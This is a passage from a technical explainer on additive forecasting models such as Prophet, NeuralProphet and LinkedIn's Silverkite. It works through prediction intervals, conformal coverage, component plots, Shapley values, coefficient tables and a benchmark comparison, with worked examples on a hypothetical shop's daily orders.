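Each row of $W$ is an ordinary linear autoregression for one distance into the future. In the shop's example, the weights on the latest value would be 0.5 for day 700, 0.25 for day 701 and 0.125 for day 702, which give the same corrections of 40, 20 and 10. The model never takes its own forecasts as inputs, so a coefficient above 1 cannot compound. The forecast for a given Saturday depends on when the shop makes it, because Thursday's forecast and Friday's use different rows of $W$.

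The drawback is the number of weights. Triebe and colleagues say forecasters commonly use twice as many lags as the horizon. Forecasting a week ahead then takes 7 × 14 = 98 weights, and forecasting 30 days ahead takes 1,800, far more than the shop's 700 days can determine. An optional penalty shrinks most of them. The penalty on each weight $\theta$ rises with $\log\big(\tfrac{1}{3e}+|\theta|\big)$, which is about five times as steep near zero as at 0.5. It therefore shrinks small weights to nearly zero and large ones only a little, much as the adaptive lasso does. With 100 lags on an hourly series, the model might keep only lags 1, 2, 3, 24, 48 and 72, which an analyst can read directly.

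Users can also insert hidden layers, which turn the module into a neural network and allow non-linear responses. The weights then show roughly which lags matter overall, but they no longer show how many orders a past value adds to a given forecast.

### Outside variables

An outside variable enters the model as a column with a coefficient. The difficulty is that forecasting requires a value in that column for each future date.

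The easiest outside variables to use are those the business sets itself, such as prices, discounts and advertising budgets. Others, such as the weather, must be forecast, and errors in those forecasts carry over into the main forecast. Suppose each extra euro of daily advertising brings the shop 0.06 orders. If the advertising forecast is off by 500 euros, the order forecast is off by 30 orders. A rolling test that fills the future rows with recorded values hides this error, because it assumes the variable's future values are known exactly.

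If an outside variable has no reliable forecast, the model can use its past values. For a horizon of $h$ days, the value from $h$ days earlier is always available. For example, last week's website visits might help forecast this week's orders. NeuralProphet treats these lagged variables the same way as the series' own past values, and keeps them separate from variables with known futures.

Even a well-chosen variable can miss an important effect. The bike-rental model includes daily temperature and precipitation, but its forecast was still well off on 15 November 2018, when Washington had its heaviest November snowfall in 29 years. The model uses one precipitation coefficient for both drizzle and snow, so it would need a separate column for snow and enough snowy days to estimate the effect.

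Because the future entries are inputs, an analyst can change them and compare the forecasts. The shop could compare daily advertising of 2,000 and 4,000 euros, and the forecast for the second plan would be 0.06 × 2,000 = 120 orders a day higher.

That arithmetic holds only if the model doesn't use past values of the series it forecasts. With a one-day lag and a coefficient of 0.5, half of each day's extra orders would carry over to the next, and the gain would climb from 120 to 180, then 210, and eventually 240 a day. If advertising works only on the day it runs, the table needs a column for the previous day's spending to cancel the carry-over.

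Using the coefficient in a scenario also assumes that it measures the effect of a deliberate change. If the shop has always raised its advertising before Christmas, the coefficient may include some of the Christmas rush, and extra spending in March would then raise sales less than predicted. The fit cannot separate the effect of advertising from that of Christmas, but a trial in which the shop varied its spending at random could.

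### Silverkite's prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. Its coverage is the share of actual values that fall inside it, so a 90% interval should have a coverage of about 90%.

Silverkite fits the forecasting model first and estimates the interval afterwards from the model's residuals, the gaps between recorded and fitted values. LinkedIn's team chose this separation because it is faster than estimating everything together and less prone to unstable results. The procedure for a 95% interval is:

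1. Fit the model and compute the residual for every past date.
2. Sort the residuals into groups by features with known future values, such as the day of the week or whether the date is a holiday.
3. In each group with at least 20 residuals, estimate the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, either from the residuals themselves or from a normal distribution centred on zero.
4. Rank these groups by the spread of their middle half, pick one near the top (the paper suggests the 90th percentile) and use its percentiles for every group that is too small.
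5. Add the two percentiles to the forecast.

*A flexible forecasting model for production systems* prints the upper percentile as 0.0975 instead of 0.975, which would put both ends of the interval below the forecast. The 2022 paper has the correct formula.

Grouping lets the interval width vary. If Saturday residuals have a standard deviation of 30 orders and other days 40, the intervals are about ±59 on Saturdays and ±78 otherwise. The threshold of 20 is a suggestion, and an example in LinkedIn's *Uncertainty Intervals* uses 5 for groups by hour of the week. With normal errors, a standard deviation estimated from 20 residuals is typically off by 16%, and one estimated from 5 by 32%.

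The method's main weakness is that residuals from the fit are smaller than forecast errors, most clearly on holidays. Suppose the shop's data contain ten annual public holidays, each occurring twice, and each holiday has its own column and almost no penalty. Each coefficient then falls midway between its two observations, so the residuals have a standard deviation of only 28 orders. The next forecast's error has a standard deviation of 49, because it combines the new day's noise with the error in the coefficient. The 20 residuals just meet the threshold, and the "95%" interval based on them would cover about 74% of future holidays.

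The interval also doesn't widen with the horizon unless short lags force a simulation, so it is as wide for a Tuesday next year as for next Tuesday. The standard error of a slope that changed on day 670 amounts to 170 orders on day 1,064, more than double the ±78 that the interval allows. The interval also leaves out errors in forecasts of outside variables. LinkedIn's 2021 comparison scored the models on MAPE and running time, not coverage.

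### Prophet's prediction intervals

Prophet widens its intervals with the horizon by simulating future slope changes. Taylor and Letham assume that the trend will go on bending as often as it did in the past, and by the same average amount. For a history of $T$ dates with $S$ changepoints and fitted slope changes $\delta_j$, the procedure is:

1. Compute the average size of a slope change, $\bar\delta = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j|\delta_j|$.
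2. Step through the future dates. On each one, change the slope with probability $S/T$, drawing the size of the change from a Laplace distribution with scale $\bar\delta$.
3. Add random noise with the standard deviation that the fit estimated.
4. Repeat this many times (1,000 by default) and read the percentiles on each date. The default interval is 80%, so it runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

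For the shop, $S$ is 25 and $T$ is 700, so the simulated trend changes slope about once every 28 days. The fitted slope changes add up to roughly 1.5 orders a day, nearly all from the slowdown at day 400, so they average 0.06. A year ahead, the simulated trends have a standard deviation of about 65 orders, and the 80% interval, which includes the noise, is roughly ±97 orders. A month ahead, the interval is ±51 orders, almost entirely because of the noise.

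These figures depend on how many candidate changepoints the analyst supplied. Over a horizon of $H$ days, the variance of the simulated trend is approximately

$$\frac{S}{T}\cdot 2\bar\delta^2\cdot\frac{H^3}{3} = \frac{2H^3}{3\,T\,S}\Big(\sum_j|\delta_j|\Big)^2$$

For the same total amount of bending in the trend, a larger $S$ gives a narrower interval. The shop's history contains one large slowdown, but Prophet averages it over 25 candidate changepoints, at most of which the trend barely bends, and projects many tiny changes. Treating the slowdown as one event in 700 days would give a standard deviation of about 320 orders a year ahead, five times Prophet's figure. One event is poor evidence for either figure, but the narrower interval that comes from doubling the number of candidates is not a sign of greater certainty.

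Prophet's *Uncertainty Intervals* warns users not to expect accurate coverage, since the trend probably won't change in the future as it did in the past. By default, the intervals also leave out uncertainty about the seasonal pattern, and including it requires full Bayesian sampling, which takes minutes instead of seconds. The default also treats the last fitted slope as exact, so the interval doesn't widen to reflect errors from fitting that slope to a short final segment. The documentation of Vangja, another forecasting package, points out that the noise level comes from the residuals of the fit, which makes it too small for the same reason as in Silverkite.

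Prophet also simulates noise that is independent from day to day. If daily errors have a standard deviation of 40 orders and are independent, the weekly total has a standard deviation of 106. If half of each day's error carries over to the next, that rises to about 165, so an interval for the week built from Prophet's simulations would be far too narrow.

### Measured coverage

Prediction intervals are often too narrow in forecasting generally. skforecast's *Probabilistic forecasting*, the documentation of a Python library, cites Hyndman's observation that intervals labelled 95% may cover only 71% to 87% of outcomes. Such intervals usually account for random error but not for errors in the parameters, the choice of model or the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

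In *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting*, Podkopaev, Xu and Lee (2024) measured Prophet's coverage on the share prices of five large American companies from January 2019 to January 2024. They refitted Prophet to the logarithm of each price every week and forecast the next five trading days, with a target coverage of 90%. They then kept Prophet's forecasts but replaced its intervals with ones that adjust to recent errors.

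| Days ahead | Prophet's own intervals | Fixed adjustment steps | Betting-based steps | Shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% | 86.0% | 84.8% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 62.9% | 86.4% | 84.9% | 78.8% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 85.4% | 84.6% | 76.3% |

More than 40% of the prices five days ahead fell outside Prophet's intervals because the intervals hardly widened over the week. Share prices are an unusually hard test for a smooth curve because a price that has drifted away from the curve tends to stay away, and Prophet doesn't use lagged values to correct for this. Prophet should do better on daily orders with a strong weekly pattern, but its intervals can fail badly when errors persist.

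The adjustment is a form of conformal prediction, which builds intervals from a model's errors on data not used to fit it. In the basic version, split conformal prediction, the forecaster collects $n$ such errors, sorts them by absolute size and takes the one at position $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$. The interval is the forecast plus or minus the size of that error. With 47 one-week tests, the shop would use the 44th smallest error. With the 11 separate 30-day tests that fit into its last 335 days, it would use the largest. The shop has no test of a one-year forecast, so the method cannot give an interval for one.

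Split conformal prediction achieves at least 90% coverage with any model, however poor, if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A break in the trend violates this condition because the errors are larger after it. In the simulations in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), most methods came close to 90% coverage on stable series. When the model developed a new systematic error, the coverage of split conformal prediction fell to about 84%, while several adaptive methods maintained theirs.

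The adaptive method with fixed steps changes the width after every outcome. For a 90% target and a step of 10 orders, the interval's half-width grows by 9 orders after a miss and shrinks by 1 after a hit, so it settles where about one outcome in ten falls outside. But the method needs prompt feedback, and a forecast a year ahead gets its first correction a year later. Large steps also make the width swing, while small ones adjust it slowly. The betting-based version chooses the step size automatically.

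Small mistakes in software can break the coverage guarantee. *pyconformal* (Manokhin, 2026) audited 13 packages and found that two popular forecasting libraries, statsforecast and mlforecast, build their conformal intervals from only two past errors by default. A new error falls within the larger of two past errors only two-thirds of the time, and a valid 90% interval needs at least nine past errors. On 4,000 simulated series, the intervals labelled 90% had coverage of 63% to 65%. With 20 errors, coverage reached 86%, still short of 90% because the libraries use an ordinary percentile instead of the slightly higher rank that the guarantee requires.

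Better coverage also requires wider intervals. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) cites a study of electricity prices by Kath and Ziel in which conformal 90% intervals covered between 89.5% and 90.3% of outcomes. Intervals from a method based on quantile regression were narrower but covered 80.9%. Average coverage can also hide long periods in which intervals cover too few outcomes, so the R package *conformalForecast* (2026) reports coverage separately for each horizon and over a moving window.

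### Forecasting peaks

A company that sizes its servers or delivery fleet needs to know how high demand might go. LinkedIn forecasts demand in the busiest minute of each hour for hundreds of its services. But an ordinary forecast of these peaks estimates their average, and roughly half of the actual peaks exceed it.

Quantile regression aims higher by changing the fitting criterion. In place of the squared error it minimises the pinball loss, which for a quantile $\beta$ and a forecast $q$ is

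$$\max\{\beta\,(y-q),\;(1-\beta)\,(q-y)\}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a forecast that is 100 orders too low adds 90 to the loss, and one that is 100 too high adds 10. The line that minimises the total loss has about one day in ten above it. A business would choose this quantile if an unserved order cost it nine times as much as a unit of idle capacity.

Silverkite can use the same feature columns with this criterion, with or without a penalty, so the forecast still splits into components. For a high quantile, the coefficients describe high days instead of average ones. If the shop's noise is always 2% of its level, the trend for the 0.9 quantile rises about 2.6% faster than the average trend, so the safety margin grows with the level. Fitting a low and a high quantile together gives a prediction interval. NeuralProphet's *Uncertainty Quantification* presents this method alongside conformal prediction.

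High quantiles need a lot of data. Only about seven of the shop's 700 days lie above the 0.99 quantile of its orders, so a few unrecorded promotions could determine that quantile. Quantile regression also extends the trend as an ordinary fit does, so a year ahead, the forecast error from a wrong final slope can far exceed the margin of 51 orders that the 0.9 quantile adds for the shop's usual noise.

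## Reading component plots and coefficient tables

An analyst can read a fitted additive model as a component plot or a coefficient table. The plot shows what each component adds to the forecast on every date. The table lists each column with its estimated coefficient and a measure of the estimate's precision.

### From coefficients to a plot

According to LinkedIn's documentation, Silverkite sorts the columns into groups, multiplies each column by its coefficient, and adds up the products in each group for every date. It can then centre the groups by subtracting each group's average and adding those averages to the constant, which leaves the forecast unchanged.

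On day 730, the shop's trend columns add 2 × 730 − 1.5 × 330 = 965 orders to the constant of 1,000. Over days 0 to 699 they added 602.9 on average, so the centred trend is 965 − 602.9 = 362.1. Saturdays make up a seventh of those 700 days and holidays make up 20 of them, so the Saturday and holiday columns contributed −21.4 and −8.6 orders on average.

| | Day 699 | Day 730 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
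| Average level | 1,572.9 | 1,572.9 | 0 |
| Trend | 346.6 | 362.1 | 15.5 |
| Saturday | 21.4 | −128.6 | −150 |
| Holiday | 8.6 | −291.4 | −300 |
| Forecast | 1,949.5 | 1,515 | −434.5 |

Both components are positive on day 699, even though it is neither a Saturday nor a holiday, because zero on a centred plot is the average over all days, including Saturdays. The height of a curve also depends on the period used for the average. If the shop centred on the last 365 days instead of all 700, the trend's contribution on day 730 would drop from 362 to 115 with no change in the forecast. Differences between two dates don't depend on the centring, so they are safer to quote.

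Component plots also depend on how the analyst chooses to group the columns. LinkedIn's example assigns each column to the first group whose pattern matches its name. Seasonality comes before trend in the list, so a column that multiplies the weekend indicator by time counts as seasonality. If weekend demand grows faster than weekday demand, the extra growth appears in the seasonal curve, not the trend curve. Columns that match no pattern go into a group named "OTHER", which is worth checking first.

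### The link to Shapley values

Tools that explain black-box forecasts often use Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the features and the winnings are the prediction. The calculation starts from the average prediction, reveals the feature values one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected prediction. It then averages each feature's credit over every possible order.

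In a linear model this has a simple answer. Let $\mu_k$ be the average of column $k$, and let $S$ be the set of columns revealed so far. If the columns are independent, the expected prediction is

$$v(S) = b_0 + \sum_{k\in S} b_k x_k + \sum_{k\notin S} b_k\mu_k$$

Revealing column $j$ replaces $b_j\mu_j$ with $b_jx_j$ and changes nothing else, whatever is already in $S$. The credit is the same in every order, so the average over orders is

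$$\phi_j = b_j(x_j-\mu_j)$$

That is the centred contribution, which for the holiday column on day 730 is −300 × (1 − 0.0286) = −291.4, as in the table. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) contains a proof along these lines. Adding up the contributions of the columns in a group gives the component. Linearity isn't essential. *FreqLens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in any forecast that is a strict sum, each part's uncentred contribution equals its Shapley value when leaving a part out means setting it to zero.

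The columns of a forecasting table are not independent. For example, the shop's day number and its "days past 400" column have a correlation of 0.85. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, distinguish two ways to handle this. The interventional version fills in unrevealed columns without regard to the revealed ones. For a linear model, it gives $b_j(x_j-\mu_j)$ even when columns are correlated, so it always matches the component plot. The observational version uses the revealed columns to predict the others, and it splits credit between correlated columns.

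For a model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ with all three features one unit above their averages, the features receive credits of 1, 2 and 3 if they are independent. If the second and third have a correlation of 0.8, the observational credits become 1, 2.4 and 2.6. Observational credit can even go to a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues fitted a linear model of mortality without body mass index, which still received credit because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference.

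The observational version works poorly for calendar columns because the date determines all of them. In a model with only a trend and a Saturday effect, knowing the day number also reveals whether the day is a Saturday, so this version would attribute half of the Saturday effect to the day number.

### The bike-rental table

Hosseini and colleagues print part of a table for daily bike rentals in Washington. The model has 3,269 observations and 49 features, with a ridge penalty of 954.5, and its fitted values account for about 75% of the variance. Four of the rows are:

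| Column | Coefficient | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weekly sine wave | 108.0 | 32.0 | 45.0 to 170.1 |
| Slope change on 12 October 2017 | −41.7 | 21.4 | −86.1 to −0.7 |
| Rentals nine days earlier | −0.015 | 0.028 | −0.069 to 0.039 |
| Average rentals 7, 14 and 21 days earlier | 0.184 | 0.046 | 0.094 to 0.272 |

If the average for the same weekday over the past three weeks is 100 rentals higher, the forecast rises by about 18, provided the other columns stay the same. The coefficient for nine days earlier is close to zero and its interval includes zero, so an analyst could drop that column and check whether the rolling-test error changes. The sine coefficient means little on its own because the weekly pattern is a sum of several waves.

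A coefficient's units depend on whether the software rescaled the columns. LinkedIn's tutorial on the same rentals, which uses 600 days from 2018 and 2019, standardises its columns. Its coefficient of 333.6 for the three-week average is therefore the change in forecast rentals when that average rises by one standard deviation. The Christmas Day coefficient is −144.7, but that column has a single 1 in 600 rows, so its standard deviation is only 0.041. The model therefore subtracts 144.7 / 0.041, or about 3,500 rentals, on Christmas Day, compared with an average of 9,633 rentals a day.

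Duplicate columns split an effect between rows of the coefficient table. The tutorial uses seven weekly waves on daily data, although the fourth, fifth and sixth only repeat the first three. Ridge gives the first and sixth cosines −57.42 each and the first and sixth sines 60.01 and −60.01, so the first wave's rows show only half of its effect. The same happens with holidays in LinkedIn's *Model Summary*, which fits the Peyton Manning page views. The Saturday before Easter is both the day after Good Friday and two days before Easter Monday, and each of its two rows shows −0.063.

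The tutorial's seventh sine completes exactly seven cycles a week, so it is zero at every daily observation and its column contains only rounding error. Standardising scales that error up to the size of a real feature. The table gives it a coefficient of 63.68 and a p-value of 0.014, with a star for significance. The printed warnings flag the seventh cosine, which is constant, but not the sine.

### Intervals after shrinkage or selection

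A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were zero. The textbook formulas for p-values assume least squares on columns that the analyst chose before seeing the data. Penalised models break that assumption, and LinkedIn notes that there is no standard way to calculate intervals for them.

For ridge, Greykite uses the bootstrap. It repeatedly samples a dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, and refits the model. The spread of the refitted coefficients gives the standard error and the interval. This measures how much the ridge estimate varies, not how far it is from the true value. With a penalty of 20 on raw columns, ridge shrank the shop's holiday effect from −300 to about −148. The bootstrap interval would run from roughly −175 to −110, and more resamples would not move it closer to −300.

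The rental model probably has the same bias. Its lag coefficients are below 1, which suggests that its columns were not scaled. If the first weekly sine overlapped with no other column, a penalty of 954.5 would shrink its coefficient to about 63% of the unpenalised value. That value would then be near 171, just outside the printed interval. The same penalty would shrink the coefficient of an indicator for a holiday that occurred nine times to only 1% of its unpenalised value.

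Coefficient tables can also mislead about rare events. The tutorial's history contains one Christmas, and about 37% of the resamples would leave it out. Those refits estimate no effect, which explains why the interval for Christmas Day runs from −187.5 to almost exactly zero. The p-value next to it is printed as "<2e-16", which overstates the evidence. Every p-value printed as an exact number in that table is a multiple of 0.002, as a two-sided count over 1,000 resamples would produce. "<2e-16" therefore means the count was zero, and 0.002 would be a more accurate upper limit.

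The lasso needs another method because it uses the data to choose which columns to keep. If software picks the strongest of 25 independent columns that have no effect and then tests it on the same data, the chance of a falsely significant result (a p-value below 0.05) is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. Greykite avoids this with multi-sample splitting. It splits the data at random, selects columns with the lasso on one part, tests them with least squares on the other, and combines the results over many splits. LinkedIn warns that the resulting intervals are calculated separately from the coefficients and may not contain them. The table also reports how likely each coefficient is to be non-zero.

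Splitting works poorly for rare holidays. A holiday that occurs once is missing from either the data used for the lasso or the data used for the test, so its p-value can't be small however large the effect. Splitting also doesn't protect Silverkite's default model, which selects changepoints with the adaptive lasso and then reports ridge intervals for them. The p-value of 0.054 for the October 2017 slope change doesn't account for the search over other dates, so it overstates the evidence for the change.

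Even without a penalty, each coefficient depends on the other terms in the model. LinkedIn's text for the Manning example gives a slope change of −2.52 in February 2010, but the table above it shows −15.32. The text apparently describes an earlier version of the model. The current version also multiplies the trend columns by day-of-week indicators and weekly waves, so the plain trend row now covers only part of the slope change.

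### Growth that trend and advertising share

Suppose a shop's orders grow by 2 a day, and its daily advertising, measured in hundreds of euros, has always equalled one tenth of the day number. It spent 1,000 euros on day 100 and 6,000 on day 600. If the trend coefficient is $b_1$ and the advertising coefficient is $b_2$, every pair with

$$b_1 + 0.1\,b_2 = 2$$

fits the history equally well. Ridge chooses the pair with the smallest $b_1^2+b_2^2$, which is $b_1 = 2/1.01 = 1.98$ and $b_2 = 0.198$. If the forecaster standardises the columns first, they become identical and ridge divides the growth evenly, so the trend adds 1 order a day and advertising adds the other.

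Now suppose the shop freezes its advertising at the current level. Only the trend keeps growing, and over the next 90 days the two models add very different numbers of orders:

| Columns | Trend (orders a day) | Effect of 100 extra euros a day (orders) | Growth over 90 days with frozen spending (orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, spending in hundreds of euros | 1.98 | 0.2 | 178 |
| Raw, spending in euros | 0.02 | 19.8 | 2 |
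| Standardised | 1 | 10 | 90 |

When spending is recorded in euros instead of hundreds of euros (the middle row), the penalty now favours advertising, because the larger numbers in that column allow a smaller coefficient. With a light penalty, all three fits are almost indistinguishable. Their forecasts also agree for as long as spending keeps to its old schedule, so a rolling-origin evaluation on this history can't distinguish between them. But their component plots show completely different reasons for the growth in orders.

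### Growth that the lags absorb

Lagged values cause a similar problem even when the model is exactly right. Suppose orders grow by 2 a day and the model includes yesterday's orders with a coefficient of 0.6:

$$y(t) = c + b\,t + 0.6\,y(t-1)$$

Yesterday's orders also grow by 2 a day, so the autoregression component grows by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 a day. The trend coefficient is the remainder, $b = 2 - 1.2 = 0.8$. Over a year, the plot shows the trend rising by 292 orders and the autoregression component by 438. A manager who reads the trend curve as underlying growth would understate that growth by 60%, and if growth slowed by 1.5 orders a day, $b$ would fall by only 0.6.

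The effects of outside variables also carry over through the lag, as when the advertising gain climbed from 120 orders a day to 240. MATILDA's *Autoregressive moving-average model with exogenous inputs*, a methods page from Utrecht University, gives the first carried-over effect as the variable's coefficient times the lag coefficient. For a lasting change, the immediate and carried-over effects add up to the variable's coefficient divided by one minus the lag coefficient. That gives the correct slope for the shop, 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. With several lags, the divisor is one minus the sum of their coefficients. In the rental table, the three averages of past values have coefficients of 0.18, 0.26 and 0.32, so the trend rows show only about a quarter of the long-run growth.

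A forecaster can avoid the conversion by applying autoregression to the errors instead of to the series, so that each coefficient keeps its usual meaning. Hyndman, in a post republished by R-bloggers (2010), sees little difference in forecasting ability between the two forms and prefers autoregressive errors because they are easier to interpret. If the model has only one lag, the forecaster can also keep the lag column and redraw the plot. The shop would draw the curve with a slope of 2 and define the autoregression component as 0.6 times yesterday's gap from that curve.

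### Reducing the overlap

Hosseini and colleagues warn that when columns overlap, the component plot describes the fitted model and may not show how much each component really contributes. They suggest choosing groups of columns whose effects are mostly unrelated, regularising, using fewer columns when data are limited, and training on enough data to tell the effects apart.

In the advertising example, regularisation gives a single answer, but that answer depends on the units. Dropping the advertising column would give a stable trend of 2 orders a day but no way to estimate the effect of spending. More data would help only if spending departed from its schedule. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) formally distinguishes inputs that overlap only by accident in the sample, which a larger sample can separate, from inputs where one determines the other, which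 no sample can separate. When one input only partly determines the other, separating them gets harder as the dependence grows. Grouping is the most useful of the four remedies here because a combined "trend and advertising" component rises by 2 orders a day in every version of the model, so the shop can report that figure with confidence.

Seasonal patterns overlap too. Cho and Matteson (2026) prove in *BASTION* when a penalised split into trend and seasonality is unique. Each penalty is zero for some shapes. A penalty on changes of slope is zero for straight lines, for example, and a penalty on departures from a repeating pattern is zero for patterns that repeat exactly. The split is unique only if no combination of these unpenalised shapes from different components cancels out. A trend and one seasonal pattern that must sum to zero meet this condition. Daily and weekly patterns together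 do not, because a pattern that repeats every 24 hours also repeats every 168, so any part of the daily cycle can move into the weekly one. Adding a smoothness penalty to each seasonal pattern makes the split unique again.

In models built from Fourier terms, the weekly and daily patterns begin to overlap when the weekly pattern has seven sine and cosine pairs, because the seventh pair repeats every day. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, say that NeuralProphet's defaults of three weekly and six daily pairs were chosen to avoid this. They generated a step-shaped series from daily and weekly patterns, which the default model fitted poorly. A model with 400 pairs for each pattern fitted it almost exactly, but its daily and weekly curves contained rapid wiggles that cancelled each other out.

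Statisticians call this concurvity: some functions of the different inputs, not all zero, add up to zero on the data, so a forecaster can add them to the components without changing the fit. To reduce it, Siems and colleagues add a term to the fitting criterion that averages the absolute correlations between all pairs of components:

$$R = \frac{2}{p(p-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\operatorname{Corr}(f_i,f_j)\big|$$

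Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th of $p$ components, evaluated on the training data. On the step-shaped series, the penalty removed most of the correlation for a small increase in error. With additive neural networks on California house prices, it cut $R$ from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the test error from 0.58 to 0.64, or about 10%. The contributions of population and number of households had largely cancelled each other out without the penalty, but both were small with it. *A Decomposition-based State Space Model for Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) uses a similar penalty to keep trend, seasonal and residual components separate in a neural forecaster.

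Low correlation between components doesn't mean that each has the right share. When Siems and colleagues gave a network two identical inputs, the penalty made it rely on one of them, and the random starting weights determined which. With a correlation of 0.9, the network favoured the correct input but did not always choose it. If the shop applied this penalty to its trend and advertising, it would push all the growth into one component, which would be wrong if both had contributed.

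In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) simulated an outcome that depends directly on three inputs, then replaced one of them with a related input that has no direct effect. The error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. They also show that components can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other nonlinearly. They recommend giving experts several models that fit about equally well, instead of a single one.

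Linear models are quick to refit, so an analyst can check whether the data determine a component by refitting with different column scales and penalties and plotting the results together. If the component changes while the forecast stays the same, the data do not determine it. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compared four ways to fit an additive model and found that the curves agreed where data were plentiful and diverged only in sparse regions. This is a particular concern in forecasting, because future values of the trend always lie outside the range of the data.

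### Model, pattern and cause

A component plot shows exactly what the model computes. On day 730, for example, the model subtracts 300 orders for the holiday. This reading suits someone who wants to check or change the forecast. Chen, Janizek and colleagues tested this reading on a model of loan defaults by setting each applicant's most important features to their average values, one after another. The model's predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by interventional Shapley values, which match centred contributions, than when they used observational ones.

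The plot is a weaker guide to patterns in the data, because a model may rely on one of several columns that carry the same information. In a second test, Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. They identified more of the 40 genes with the observational values, which share credit within the group, than with the interventional ones. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also recommends the interventional version for explaining a model and the observational one for exploring relationships in the data. For the shop with scheduled advertising, the pattern in the data is that orders and spending rose together.

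Neither version identifies causes. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the documentation for the SHAP software package for Shapley values, uses simulated data on customer renewals. Advertising spend ranks among the three most important features for predicting renewal, but it has no direct effect on renewal in the simulation. It is predictive only because it is correlated with factors that do affect renewal directly, such as how much customers use the product. A company that raised its advertising because of that ranking would waste the money.

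Estimating an input's causal effect on orders requires variation in the input that the other influences on orders don't explain. Double machine learning isolates this variation in existing data by predicting both orders and spending from the other influences, then regressing the unexplained part of orders on the unexplained part of spending. *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) reports that controlling for several such influences in this way gave the correct sign for a causal effect in a real retail dataset. The method would not work in the advertising example, because the day number predicts spending perfectly and leaves no unexplained part. If the shop had varied its spending at random around the schedule, with a standard deviation of 500 euros a day, 700 days of orders would have given the effect of 100 euros with a standard error of about 0.3 orders, which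 is precise enough to distinguish an effect of 0.2 orders from one of 10.

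## Accuracy among additive and classical models

Hosseini and colleagues concluded from their experience at LinkedIn that it is "possible to achieve high accuracy without sacrificing interpretability". Their evidence consists of internal results on LinkedIn's metrics and a 2022 benchmark that compared Silverkite with Prophet and seasonal ARIMA, a form of ARIMA with extra terms for values one season back.

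### LinkedIn's 2022 benchmark

The team used nine public datasets: solar power, wind power, electricity consumption, road traffic, bike rentals, Bitcoin transactions, Wikipedia views of Peyton Manning's page, sunspots and the supply of new houses in the United States. They used the traffic data at both hourly and daily frequency, which made ten series. Each series had two or three forecast horizons, for a total of 24 cases.

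Every test used rolling origins. The team refitted each model for 365 successive dates on daily series, and every four hours over the last 30 to 365 days on hourly series. All three tools ran on default settings, and Prophet received the same holiday calendars as Silverkite. The table gives the average MASE.

| Data | Horizon | Silverkite | Prophet | Seasonal ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 1 hour | 0.741 | 2.047 | 1.178 |
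| Hourly | 24 hours | 0.945 | 2.034 | 3.429 |
| Daily | 1 day | 0.940 | 1.527 | 1.358 |
| Daily | 7 days | 1.097 | 1.539 | 1.515 |
| Daily | 30 days | 1.251 | 1.575 | 1.705 |
| Monthly | 1 month | 0.333 | 1.289 | 0.303 |
| Monthly | 12 months | 0.579 | 1.292 | 0.724 |

Silverkite had the lowest error in 20 of the 24 cases. ARIMA had the lowest in the other four, which were wind power at both horizons, Bitcoin transactions 30 days ahead and house supply one month ahead. Silverkite came last on wind power a day ahead, with an error of 0.742 against 0.706 for Prophet and 0.626 for ARIMA. Wind depends more on the weather than on the calendar, so seasonal columns help little there. Silverkite's MASE was below 1 in 17 cases, compared with 8 for each of the other models.

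Silverkite was also quick to train. On two years of hourly data it took 31 seconds on a laptop, against 142 for Prophet and 174 for ARIMA. On eight years of daily data Silverkite took 4.8 seconds, Prophet 16.9 and ARIMA 8.0. Prophet was faster only on monthly data, for which it builds few features. Once trained, Silverkite produced a one-day forecast in half a second, Prophet in two seconds and ARIMA almost instantly.

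The smaller comparison in *A flexible forecasting model for production systems* covered three daily series: the Manning page views, Australian temperatures and Beijing air pollution. One day ahead, the average MAPE was 41.0% for Silverkite, 41.8% for an automatic ARIMA and 64.8% for Prophet. Seven days ahead, they were 53.5%, 55.8% and 57.0%. Prophet's error fell as the horizon grew, which is odd because it makes almost the same forecast for a date whenever it runs. The one-day test covers only 16 days per series, so a few pollution readings near zero could easily have caused this. ARIMA was the fastest here, taking 0.4 to 0.5 minutes on average, compared with 0.6 for Silverkite and 2.2 for Prophet.

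### Weak points in the design

The LinkedIn team was testing its own software, Silverkite. Two of the daily series, the Manning page views and the bike rentals, are also the examples the team uses throughout its documentation, so Silverkite's defaults may suit them unusually well. Silverkite also ran in an automatic mode that chooses among ready-made configurations based on the data, an advantage Prophet's defaults lack.

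ARIMA seems to have run without a weekly or daily season, which would explain its poor scores. A seasonal ARIMA model can always repeat the value from one season back, so it should score about 1 or better when the season is strong. On daily road traffic, ARIMA scored 1.921 one day ahead, against 0.840 for Prophet, and on hourly electricity it scored 6.738 a day ahead. The team reports using the Python library pmdarima with its default settings, which set the season length to one step, meaning no season.

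Ten series are also too few for stable averages. Without the Bitcoin data, Prophet's average one-day-ahead error on the daily series falls from 1.527 to 0.889, and Silverkite's from 0.940 to 0.734. Some of the series are unusually smooth because they are themselves averages, over 321 customers for the electricity data and many road sensors for the traffic data. A retailer usually forecasts sales of single products in single shops, which are far noisier.

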